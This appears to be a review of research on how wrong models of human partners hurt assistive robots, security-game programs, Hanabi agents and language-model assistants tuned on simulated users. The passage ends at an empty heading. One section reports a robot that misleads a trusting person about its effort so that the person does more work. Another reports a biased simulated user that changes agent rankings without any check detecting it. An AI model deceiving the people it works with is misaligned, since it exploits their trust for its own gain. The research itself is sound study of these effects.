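The near-optimal person already knows the best option and asks for it about nine times out of ten. Each row of the table shows how much one robot changed each person's total reward compared with no help.

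| Robot assumes | Actual person: greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
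| Near-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The robot that assumed a near-optimal person made four of the five learners worse off. In 16 of the 20 combinations where the robot assumed the wrong kind of learner, the person did better than with the near-optimal assumption, but the person did better than with no help in only 9. For the greedy learner, the loss from any wrong model was larger than the entire modeling gain of 2.13.

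Overestimating the person's skill did more harm than underestimating it. A robot that assumed a Thompson or UCL learner still gave a near-optimal person most of the available benefit, but one that assumed a near-optimal person lowered the greedy learner's reward by 3.95. A designer who did not know which of the six people the robot would meet should have assumed a greedy learner, because that robot had the highest average, 0.72, and the best worst case. The robot that assumed the skillful Gittins strategy had the lowest average, −1.15.

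A robot that assumes the person is near-optimal fails here because it mistakes a lack of experience for a preference. Suppose a greedy learner tries a good option once, gets nothing, and goes back to a mediocre option. The robot sees repeated requests for the mediocre option, concludes that it is the best, and keeps choosing it. The learner then gets no new information about the good option and no reason to change their request. Chan and colleagues prove that this can go on forever. A robot that accurately models how the person learns would choose the neglected option a few times so the person could learn more about it.

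Some learners who did worse alone were easier to help. The win-stay strategy performs poorly when the person works alone, but it lets the robot infer from each request whether the last choice was rewarded. With the right model, the robot reduced this learner's total shortfall to 3.5 points, almost as low as the 3.2 points of the best learner working alone.

Poor inference didn't always lead to poor help either. After five requests from the greedy, Thompson and UCL learners, a robot that assumed its partner was near-optimal gave the true payoff probabilities less weight, on average, than it had before seeing any requests. Yet over 50 rounds, the same assumption raised the UCL learner's reward by 1.28.

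Some of the numbers reflect imperfect training. With the right model, a robot should never make a person worse off, since it could grant every request. But the robot trained with the Gittins learner reduced that learner's reward by 0.71. The Thompson and UCL learners did slightly better with a wrong model than with the right one. Differences of a few tenths of a point between robots may therefore be unrelated to the robots' assumptions about the learner.

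### Errors that change the plan

A model can be wrong about many things without changing what the agent should do. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) relies on this to help people with tasks such as physical therapy, where the effort comes long before the benefit. At each step, an assistant can make the exercise less burdensome, encourage the person to give more weight to the future, or do nothing. The assistant models the person as moving along a single line from giving up to full recovery.

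The best plan for such a person divides the line into at most three parts. Far from the goal, no help is enough to make them exercise. Closer to it, help works, and closer still they no longer need it. The assistant therefore only needs to use the model to find the boundaries and the better kind of help. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by using the simple model for any person, however complicated, if the best plan for them has the same form.

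They tested the assistant with simulated people who departed from the model in twelve ways, such as having a burden that varied from day to day or choosing actions partly at random. When the departures were small, the assistant earned a higher average reward than the best of five alternatives in ten of the twelve tests, though the paper's text gives the number as nine. The clear exception was an error about how far the person was from the goal. On an 8-by-5 grid, moving the goal by one square lowered the assistant's reward to −21.2, compared with −15.6 for the best alternative. When the goal was moved four squares, the rewards were −35.8 and −24.5. This error matters because the plan depends directly on the distance to the goal.

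Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) measured the effect of numerical errors more directly in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*. Their assistant chooses which medical test to show a simulated doctor, who gradually learns how much weight each result deserves. The version used for the measurements has two tests, and the assistant can show one per patient. The doctor estimates the missing result from the one they see.

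When the researchers changed one of the assistant's inputs by 10 percent, it kept at least 98.4 percent of its performance on average. An error of 50 percent in the doctor's learning speed lowered performance by only 1.5 percent, but the same error in the assistant's view of how to estimate the missing result lowered performance by 19 percent. These figures come from a single example with two tests, so they don't show that assistants can generally tolerate errors of 10 percent.

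Wrongly assuming that the two test results were unrelated did more damage. Under that assumption, the best plan is to show the doctor the same test every time. Guan and colleagues found that the best such plan achieved 93 percent of optimal performance when the correlation between the results was 0.5, but only 53 percent when it was 0.99. The doctor never learned how to weigh the unseen test, yet still used an estimate of its result. The researchers prove that always showing the same test can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan when the results are correlated.

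An assistant that only makes suggestions also has to predict whether the person will follow them. In an example by Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a person can go left and collect 0.5, or go right and face a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Left alone, the person goes left and gets 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random. The best joint plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that makes the coordination form of the near-optimal assumption suggests that. If the person accepts each suggestion with probability α, the result is

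(1 − α)/2 + α²

This is lower than 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2. At α = 0.3, for example, it is 0.44, because the person sometimes accepts the first suggestion and then ignores the second.

Which error does more damage depends on the payoffs. In a larger navigation task, Dieckow and Murena found that performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated the person's willingness to accept suggestions. In the small example, overestimating α loses at most 0.06, while underestimating it can lose 0.5, because the assistant never suggests the better route to someone who would have followed it.

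Dieckow and Murena's Bayesian assistant estimates α and the person's habits as it goes along. In a test where people accepted at most 30 percent of suggestions, it did as well as an assistant that was given these values from the start, and significantly better than a simpler assistant that always suggested the best joint plan. When the person acted at random, a behavior its model did not cover, it did about as well as the simpler assistant.

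### Being wrong about what the partner thinks

Some models describe how the partner reasons about the agent, and they can be wrong about how far that reasoning goes. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. In each round, either the robot or the person, but not both, can bring up to two plates. Each gets a point for every plate on the table and loses points for their own effort, so each scores higher if the other does the work. The person doesn't know how many points the robot loses for carrying plates.

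If the person already knew that the robot finds carrying easy, the robot would bring two plates in each round and score 2.4. A trusting person assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them. If it brings only one plate in the first round, they conclude that carrying is hard for it and bring two themselves in the second. The robot then scores 2.8, while the person's score falls from 4 to 2. But a person who realizes that the robot might be misleading them, and who started out fairly sure that it finds carrying easy, isn't convinced and leaves the second round to the robot too.

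We can calculate from the paper's numbers what happens if the robot mistakes this more suspicious person for a trusting one. It brings one plate and waits, the person also waits, and the robot scores only 0.8. Compared with simply carrying the plates, trying to influence the person gains the robot 0.4 if they are trusting and loses it 1.6 if they aren't, so it should try only if it is at least 80 percent sure that they are trusting. The person's preferences and abilities are the same in both cases, so the whole loss comes from a mistake about one step of reasoning.

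Losey and Sadigh tested a similar idea in a simulation where a robot and a person push a table towards a goal. A robot that assumed the person was trusting began by pushing the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it cared little about the goal and that they should do more of the work. If the person learned from the robot's actions, both of them did better than under two simpler strategies, but if not, the robot could do worse than under either one. It lost less if it assumed that people learn quickly, because it then put less effort into sending this signal.

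### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, let a robot car rely on its model of another driver only while the model predicts well. A safety monitor takes over the controls when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. A standard monitor guards against anything the other car could physically do, so it intervenes often. The researchers' monitor ignores movements with a probability below 0.001 under the model.

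Their model assumes that the driver either yields to the robot or expects the robot to yield. The robot infers which is true, along with the noise level β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. If neither assumption explains the driver's behavior, the robot assigns more probability to the lower values of β and its predictions spread out, so the monitor goes back to guarding against almost anything the driver might do.

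Suppose the driver repeatedly chooses between two maneuvers, one of which is better for them by one unit of reward. If the three values of β are equally likely at first, the robot has to see the better maneuver 18 times in a row before its estimate of the probability of the worse one falls below 0.1 percent. If the driver then chooses the worse one just once, the estimate jumps to about 27 percent. A single choice can undo the confidence the robot gained slowly because a driver with β = 20 would almost never make that choice.

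In a simulated roundabout, when the driver followed the model, the standard monitor was active for an average of 23.3 time steps per interaction and the new monitor for 4.7. With a distracted driver who kept the same controls whatever the robot did, the averages were almost equal, at 42.1 and 41.7. There were no collisions with either monitor. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate, so that the robot trusted its model completely, the monitor was active for only 11.3 steps with the distracted driver, and the collision rate was 25 percent.

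Each main test had only 20 interactions, so zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. Even so, the comparison shows how a model that makes a robot more efficient with one driver can make it dangerous with another.

The confidence estimate limits the damage from a wrong model but doesn't make the model useful. Tian and colleagues also tested a model in which the driver ignored the robot. When the driver was actually willing to yield, the confidence estimate stayed low and the monitor was active for 24.7 steps, slightly longer than the standard monitor. The robot stayed safe but got no benefit from modeling the driver.

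This protection depends on the monitor detecting the model's error in time. A distracted driver who doesn't react to the robot gives some warning before the cars meet. But if a driver fits the model perfectly until they suddenly accelerate, the monitor may have already let the robot get too close.

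## Experiments with people in other games and tasks

Simulated people behave only in ways their designers thought of. A series of experiments on guarding an airport provides the most direct comparison, with real people, between a fitted model and a robust method. The people played attackers rather than partners, but the two sides' payoffs were not exact opposites, so an attacker's mistake could hurt the defending program, as a partner's would.

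### Guarding targets against human attackers

In these games, a program decides how likely it is to guard each target. A person sees the probabilities and both sides' payoffs, then picks one target to attack. If x is the probability that a target has a guard, an attack on it is worth

A = x × (attacker's penalty) + (1 − x) × (attacker's reward)

to the attacker and

D = x × (defender's reward) + (1 − x) × (defender's penalty)

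to the defender, where the penalties are negative numbers. A program that expects perfectly rational attackers can do very badly. An attacker who picks the second-best target might give up a tenth of a point while the defender loses five.

One way to prepare for such attackers is BRQR, short for "best response to quantal response". It uses the Boltzmann-rational model, so it predicts that the person will attack target i with probability

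q(i) ∝ exp(β · A(i))

and chooses the guard probabilities that maximize the sum of q(i) · D(i) over all targets. The noise level β has to come from data.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an alternative called MATCH. It keeps the near-optimal assumption, in the sense that attackers pursue their own payoff, but limits the damage if they don't do so perfectly. Let i* be the attacker's best target. MATCH maximizes D(i*) on the condition that

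D(i*) − D(i) ≤ k · (A(i*) − A(i))

for every target i that might be unguarded. With k = 1, an attacker who gives up half a point by choosing badly can lower the defender's payoff by at most half a point. At k = 0 the method guards against the worst case, and with a very large k it plans for a perfectly rational attacker. Pita and colleagues used k = 1 throughout and never tuned it.

The experiments involved 363 people, who earned or lost money according to their results. Each game had eight gates and three guards. The researchers chose 100 sets of payoffs for which the guard probabilities from MATCH and BRQR ranged from similar to very different. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of them and BRQR in 6.

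The model's errors explain much of this result. For each set of payoffs, the researchers tested whether people's choices could have come from the distribution BRQR predicted. In the 83 sets where the test rejected the model, MATCH won 40 times and BRQR 3 times. In the other 17, MATCH won twice and BRQR 3 times. Each test used the choices of only 25 to 42 people, so a model that passed could still have been somewhat wrong.

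BRQR's β of 0.75 was based on an earlier study, so the researchers also refitted it. They estimated β separately for 15 of the sets in which MATCH had won, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. With 41 new participants, MATCH still won in 8 sets, and there was no significant difference in the other 7. Some of BRQR's improvement was probably luck, because the researchers had picked sets in which it had already lost. The refitted model also failed the test of fit in all 15 sets, which suggests that the formula itself was wrong.

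A year later, a better formula reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, supposed that people don't calculate expected payoffs, but simply add up what they see on the screen:

q(i) ∝ exp(−9.85 · xᵢ + 0.37 · rewardᵢ + 0.15 · penaltyᵢ)

where the reward and penalty are the attacker's. The three weights came from 33 people who had played ten games each. They imply that raising a target's guard probability by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on it by more than 60 percent, and that it would take about 2.7 extra points of reward to offset this. The new model, called SUQR, passed the test of fit in 51 percent of the earlier payoff sets. In the same comparison, the old model passed in 8 percent.

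The table shows in how many sets of payoffs each method did significantly better, for both papers.

| Fitted model | Attackers | Best response to fitted model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β from an earlier study | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Boltzmann, β refitted for each set | Online workers, 8 targets | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| SUQR | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
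| SUQR, same weights | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, same weights | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, refitted on 388 choices | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the researchers used the model on a group or a game it was not fitted to. The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and their choices were closer to optimal than the online workers' choices. Against the experts, the best response to SUQR had a higher average than MATCH in 11 of the 22 sets, compared with 16 of 22 against the online workers. So this mismatch removed most of the advantage over MATCH. But in all 22 sets, the same policy still beat a program that assumed perfectly rational attackers, and the difference was significant in 19 of them. In the larger game, refitting the model restored much of the lost advantage.

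Nguyen and colleagues also built a stronger version of MATCH, which measured the attacker's losses with SUQR's formula and used the fitted model to choose k. The best response to SUQR beat this version in 5 sets and lost to it in 3, and the difference was not significant in 14. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what attackers pay attention to, and a robust method could use that knowledge almost as well as a best response could.

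### Fitting a model to one round of play

The attackers in those experiments faced strategies that never changed. By contrast, in Kar, Fang and colleagues' *A Game of Thrones* (2015), people played poachers in five rounds over several weeks, and the program refitted its model after each round. The park had 25 cells and nine rangers. An average of 38 people per experiment finished all five rounds.

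In the first round, the program had no data and used Maximin, the strategy with the best worst case. From the second round on, it played a best response to a fitted model, while a comparison group continued to face Maximin. Every earlier kind of fitted model did significantly worse than Maximin in the second round. In one park, the defender averaged −5.26 with a version of SUQR and −0.18 with Maximin. In another park, the same SUQR version beat Maximin from the third round on, but it took all five rounds to make up its early losses.

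In the first fits, which used data from 48 people, SUQR's weight on guard probability was positive, as if rangers attracted poachers, and its weight on the poacher's reward was slightly negative. A likely reason is that Maximin puts more rangers where there are more animals, so the effects of rangers and animals were hard to separate in the data. Kar and colleagues prove that the best response to a positive weight is to put the rangers in fixed places, which leaves every other cell unguarded. They avoided this by letting the model distort probabilities the way people might, and the version that averaged −5.26 already included this correction.

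More data of the same kind would have helped little, because the poachers had seen only the guard probabilities that Maximin produced, and a best response to the fitted model then used probabilities they had never faced. One of the models was supposed to be robust because its strategy was chosen for the worst case among all the fitted versions of SUQR, but it also lost to Maximin in the second round. Preparing for the worst case among fitted models offers little protection if they all share the same gap in their data.

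The poachers also learned from earlier rounds. About 75 percent of those who succeeded in one round attacked a similar target in the next, compared with 52 percent of those who failed. The researchers' own model, SHARP, predicts this reaction and limits how much it adjusts for past results in the early rounds, when people have seen few kinds of target. In the second round, it scored −0.10 in the park where SUQR scored −5.26, and it did better than the other fitted models in every round. Without the limit, SHARP did worse, though still better than SUQR.

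### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other what to play, and a team can score up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Playing well depends heavily on what hints imply beyond their literal content, so a player who misjudges how a partner interprets hints can ruin a game.

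In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone of human players on about 235,000 games from a board game website. The clone predicted 64 percent of people's moves in new games. A plain best response to the clone scored 23.19 when paired with it, while the clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself. The researchers suspected that part of this improvement came from unusual moves that worked only because the clone reacted to them oddly.

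Their alternative, piKL3, stays close to human play. In training, it learns to choose the move a that maximizes

Q(a) + λ · log π(a)

where Q(a) is the predicted score and π(a) is the probability that the clone would make that move. With λ = 0.1, if people make one move a hundred times as often as another, the agent prefers the rarer move only if it expects to gain at least 0.46 points from it. The agent also trains with improved versions of the clone that play at several levels of skill. During a real game it searches ahead, but it departs from its trained policy mainly to avoid serious mistakes.

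In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with each of three partners. They averaged 16.73 with the plain best response, 17.18 with piKL3 and 14.54 with a human expert. The difference between the two programs was far too small to be statistically significant. piKL3's lead over the experts was only about 1.4 standard errors, if we treat the two sets of games as independent.

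Experts then played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two programs. With piKL3 they averaged 22.23 points and got perfect scores in 32 percent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 percent with the plain best response. Hu and colleagues report p-values of .097 for the difference in points and .058 for the difference in perfect scores, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about .19 and .11, so the evidence that staying close to human play helped is weak.

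A plain best response to a wrong model therefore didn't collapse here, unlike the planner in Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, though it scored much lower with the mixed group than with the clone. In the first experiment, only the self-described experts did worse with it than with a human expert. These 14 participants averaged 23.14 with another expert and 16.93 with the plain best response. The clone's training games averaged 15.88, so they included relatively little expert play.

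These experiments don't show how much agents gain from modeling people, because no participant played with an agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues note that such agents score about 16 with a similar clone, compared with about 23 for their own two agents, but that comparison favors agents that trained with a clone.

Later work has mostly avoided the expense of human testing. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, provide standard test partners instead. They trained models to imitate players in more than 147,000 games from another website, then improved the models with reinforcement learning while penalizing departures from human play. Researchers can train on only 3,079 of the games and have to test their agents through a server, which makes it harder to exploit the test partners' quirks. But all the games follow one community's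 conventions, so an agent that does well with these partners might still do badly with the casual players in Hu and colleagues' first experiment.

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to tell people how the agent plays. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) trained Hanabi agents to follow a strategy described in ordinary language. People coordinated with the agents much better when they knew the description.

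### Deeper reasoning that helped only in simulation

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, tested whether an agent benefits from reasoning one step further than its partner. A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without communicating, and the team's score depends on how many people they rescue. In some trials, both should go to the same room so that the firefighter can hold back the fire while the medic works. In others, each room holds few victims, and the players should split up. In the rest, one room is the better choice for each player whatever the other does.

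The simpler agent, called level 1, learns from experience which kinds of room have worked well and ignores its partner. The level-2 agent assumes that its partner is a level-1 learner, predicts which room the partner will choose, and uses that prediction to pick its own. Both use a theory of human memory in which recent and similar experiences have the most influence. In simulations, pairs with one agent of each level did better than pairs of the same level, especially when the two agents needed to choose different rooms.

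The researchers then recruited 240 people and kept the data from 194. Each person played 90 trials with one kind of partner and never saw the partner's choices, so they couldn't reason about the partner directly. On a scale from the worst to the best possible result in each trial, teams with the level-2 agent averaged 0.64 and teams with the level-1 agent averaged 0.65, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .246). Teams with a random partner averaged 0.54 and teams with an optimal one averaged 0.86, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

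The level-2 agent's partner model was more than slightly wrong. At best it predicted 65 percent of people's choices between two rooms, where guessing would get 50 percent. In a trial where the players should separate, an agent that goes to the room it thinks its partner won't choose is right only when its prediction is correct. When the researchers fitted the model's five parameters to each person, accuracy rose to 80 percent within the first five blocks of three trials.

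To test whether the fitted models would have helped, Seow and colleagues replayed people's recorded choices with agents that used them. The level-2 agent now did better in the trials where the players should separate, and its advantage over the unfitted version grew as the game went on. But they had fitted each model to the same choices they replayed. In a live game, an agent would have to learn the parameters while playing, and the person might have learned different things because the agent's new choices changed the results. The replay shows that better predictions could help, but it overstates how much an agent could gain with someone new.

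### A model of what people think the agent wants

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), the agent also reasoned about its partner, and this clearly helped real people. A person and an agent move around a grid, each with two possible goals, a star and a triangle. They score if they reach the same kind of goal without colliding.

The researchers recorded the moves of 190 people and trained a clone to imitate them. The clone predicted 79 percent of moves in new games, compared with 45 percent for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. The researchers then trained one agent with the clone and another with a simulated person who also watches the agent's moves and infers its goal by Bayes' rule. The simulated person takes the probability of each move from the clone, and so expects the agent to move as people do rather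 than along the shortest path.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The agent that allowed for people's beliefs had the highest average score, ahead of the agent trained with the plain clone (p < .0001). The clone-trained agent did better than a self-play agent (p < .0001) but did not differ significantly from an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

Yu and colleagues also tested each agent with different simulated people, which lets us estimate how risky the belief model was. With simulated people who interpret the agent's moves, the belief-based agent scored 0.77 and the clone-trained agent 0.66. With those who don't, the agents scored 0.58 and 0.63 respectively. If everyone were one of these two types, the belief-based agent would be the better choice when at least 34 percent of people interpreted its moves. In a smaller version of the task,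 where the person and the agent moved on separate grids, that threshold was 85 percent. Yet in another experiment with 300 people, the belief-based agent was again significantly better in that version.

This is surprising because people in the study who watched recordings of another agent identified its goal only 59 percent of the time. The belief model matched 58 percent of their guesses. The agent probably succeeded because it made its goal obvious. In one layout it moved up towards the star early on, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same kind of goal. A clear signal can help an attentive partner even if the model is wrong about how they interpret it.

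### People who avoid a gamble

In Kwon, Biyik and colleagues' *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a robot arm helps a person stack cups. The person can build a stable tower worth 20 points, or one worth 105 points that falls 80 percent of the time. The unstable tower earns 21 points on average, so a Boltzmann-rational model can't give the stable tower a probability above one half, whatever its β. But 84 percent of people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and so did 75 percent of those who worked with the robot.

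The risk-aware model replaces each positive reward R with R^α, so that large rewards count for less than their face value, and each probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The model treats losses similarly but gives them extra weight. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1 (which leaves probabilities unchanged), the certain 20 points are worth 8.1 and the gamble is worth 5.2. The Boltzmann formula then predicts that most people will choose the stable tower.

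Ten people each built a tower once with a robot that used the risk-aware model and once with a robot that used the Boltzmann model. They finished faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05) than with the Boltzmann robot, which often reached for the cup they wanted. The paper also reports that the risk-aware robot's arm moved a significantly shorter distance, but the published t(9) = 2.24 gives p ≈ .052 in a two-sided test.

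The risk-aware model predicts people better only when the decision is close. Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would drive through a yellow light. When the light was very likely to turn red, stopping was optimal and both models predicted people's answers equally well. The risk-aware model predicted better when the chance of red was only 5 percent and most people still stopped. In other questions, where one option was clearly better, people chose it 93 percent of the time.

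The robot also didn't need an accurate probability, because it would reach for the same cup whether the chance of a stable tower was 60 or 90 percent. A simple count of earlier choices would have been enough in this task. The extra parameters matter more in unfamiliar situations. The researchers tested this with 17 people by fitting the models to their moves in one maze and predicting their moves in another. The risk-aware model's predictions were significantly better, but the researchers warn that this model could overfit with too little data.

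An agent can also learn a single fact about each person while they work together. In Natarajan, Xue and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, and each can see dangers the other misses. The robot estimates how likely the person is to accept its interventions and uses this to decide when to intervene. In an experiment with 25 people, teams scored significantly more with this robot than with one that followed fixed rules. But the adaptive robot also planned further ahead. The researchers tested a planner without the human model in simulation but not with people, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from modeling the person.

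### Data, stakes and adaptation

The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The roughly 330 choices first used to train SUQR covered ten guard strategies, but its first fit in the poaching game came from a single one. The amount of data doesn't explain which models worked. SUQR beat MATCH after training on those 330 choices, while the Hanabi clone, trained on hundreds of thousands of games, was still a poor guide to experts.

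A model's errors did the most harm when the agent could act on them in extreme ways. The poaching program could set 25 guard probabilities freely, so a wrong weight could lead it to leave whole areas unguarded. In the rescue and cup tasks, each agent had only a few options. With its poor predictions, the level-2 agent scored about the same as the level-1 agent, and the Boltzmann robot's mistakes mostly wasted time. Of these studies, only the Hanabi experiments compared a plain best response with a more restrained one in a cooperative task. They changed the partner model and added search at the same time, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of restraint.

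These comparisons are harder to interpret because people adapt to their partners. In the cooking games, people gave way to inflexible agents, which hid some of the agents' faults. The Hanabi experts knew which program they were playing with and could have learned its habits over as many as ten games. If the plain best response had stranger habits, learning them would have reduced piKL3's advantage, but Hu and colleagues report only averages over all the games. In the grid task, the gain came from adaptation, because the agent could help only if people responded to its signals. Seow and colleagues hid the agent's choices, so people could not react to them. This made the test of their model cleaner but removed one way that real teams can recover from a wrong prediction.

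## Language-model assistants tuned on simulated users

Experiments with hundreds of people are too expensive to repeat for every version of a language-model assistant, so developers often have a second language model play the user. They use these simulated users to score finished assistants and, increasingly, to train new ones. In training, the simulated user serves as a detailed model of the human partner, and the resulting assistant is an approximate best response to it.

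Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical training loop. The simulated user receives a short description, hidden from the assistant, of a goal such as making a text more concise. Each sends up to five messages. Two other language models then read the conversation and the hidden goal, and grade the assistant from 0 to 10. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies from high-scoring conversations more likely, and the cycle repeats until the average grade stops rising.

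The assistant practices only in situations that the simulated user creates. For example, if that user always explains everything in the first message, the assistant never learns to handle vague requests. The graders can also misjudge what people want, but that is an error about preferences rather than user behavior.

### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user is usually an assistant model told to act like a person, and it keeps many of an assistant's habits. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1 percent of its turns, compared with 29 percent for people, and was polite in 49 percent, compared with 15 percent for people. Simulated users often gave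 a name, an email address and an order number all at once, where a customer might just ask for help with a return. They also complained less than people and were quicker to suggest another approach.

Simulated users are also more alike than real ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how little the wording of different opening messages overlapped, and real users scored 94 percent while GPT-4o, simulating users, scored 74 percent. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o then dropped the user role and tried to answer the question 61 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini did this much less often, so a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user.

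### Misleading scores

In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of the tasks when the users were people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, completing up to 77.8 percent of the tasks. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

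These rates come from an automatic check of the shop's or airline's database, and participants often disagreed with the result. They considered 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check successful, and a third of those that passed only partly successful at best.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded 82 to 84 percent of the time when three leading models played the user and 63.6 percent of the time with people. The figure for people is the same as the GPT-5.2 agent's. If it was taken from the earlier study, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent, not to simulated users being easier.

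Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test an agent that used GPT-4o. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, replacing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. For the tests with people, they chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent had completed the easiest tasks in all five attempts with a simulated user and had never completed the hardest.

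This selection makes the agent's average success rate with the simulated user exactly 50 percent, and with US participants it was 45.2 percent. The overall difference is small because larger errors partly cancel out. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent.

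The first of these gaps is probably exaggerated. An agent that can complete a task one time in five still has a 33 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the hardest tasks may therefore have been easier than they looked, and new runs with the same simulated user would have shown this. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because new runs would tend to rise toward the overall average of about 68 percent, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

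The simulated user was a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated user, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

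The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gaps between real and simulated users were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

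Researchers paid the participants in both τ-bench studies to pursue assigned goals. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that such comparisons miss an important decision, because real customers can lose interest and leave. A simulated user in τ-bench stops only when it achieves its goal. Simulated users may therefore differ from real customers even more than they differ from these participants.

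One study, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026), did use records of real customers, from 31,865 online shopping sessions. Language models with only a prompt correctly predicted 11.9 percent of the customers' actions, and a model fine-tuned on such data predicted 17.3 percent. As with chess moves, some of the remaining error is unavoidable.

### Whether the ranking changes

If a simulated user raises every assistant's score by the same amount, a developer can still use it to choose the best assistant. Neither τ-bench study tests this with people, because each used only one agent in its human conversations.

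Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on math problems and half on writing documents. They averaged people's ratings for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document, which gave 27 averages per task. The rank correlation between these averages and ratings from simulated conversations was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for writing. When the simulated user had a profile of the person's knowledge or preferences and writing style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means that people and the simulated user agree on which of two averages is higher about three times out of four.

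A developer testing a new assistant should probably expect less agreement than this, because the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulated users were meant to reproduce. In the writing task, people also gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from recognizing that those two were weak.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested six simulated users against 351 real work sessions. The one from *SimulatorArena* came closest to the reference ranking of agents, but another better reproduced users' behavior, both as a group and individually. The researchers also instructed a simulated user to favor one agent by excusing its errors. This changed the agents' ranks, yet none of four existing sets of quality checks detected the problem.

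### Training gains that disappeared with people

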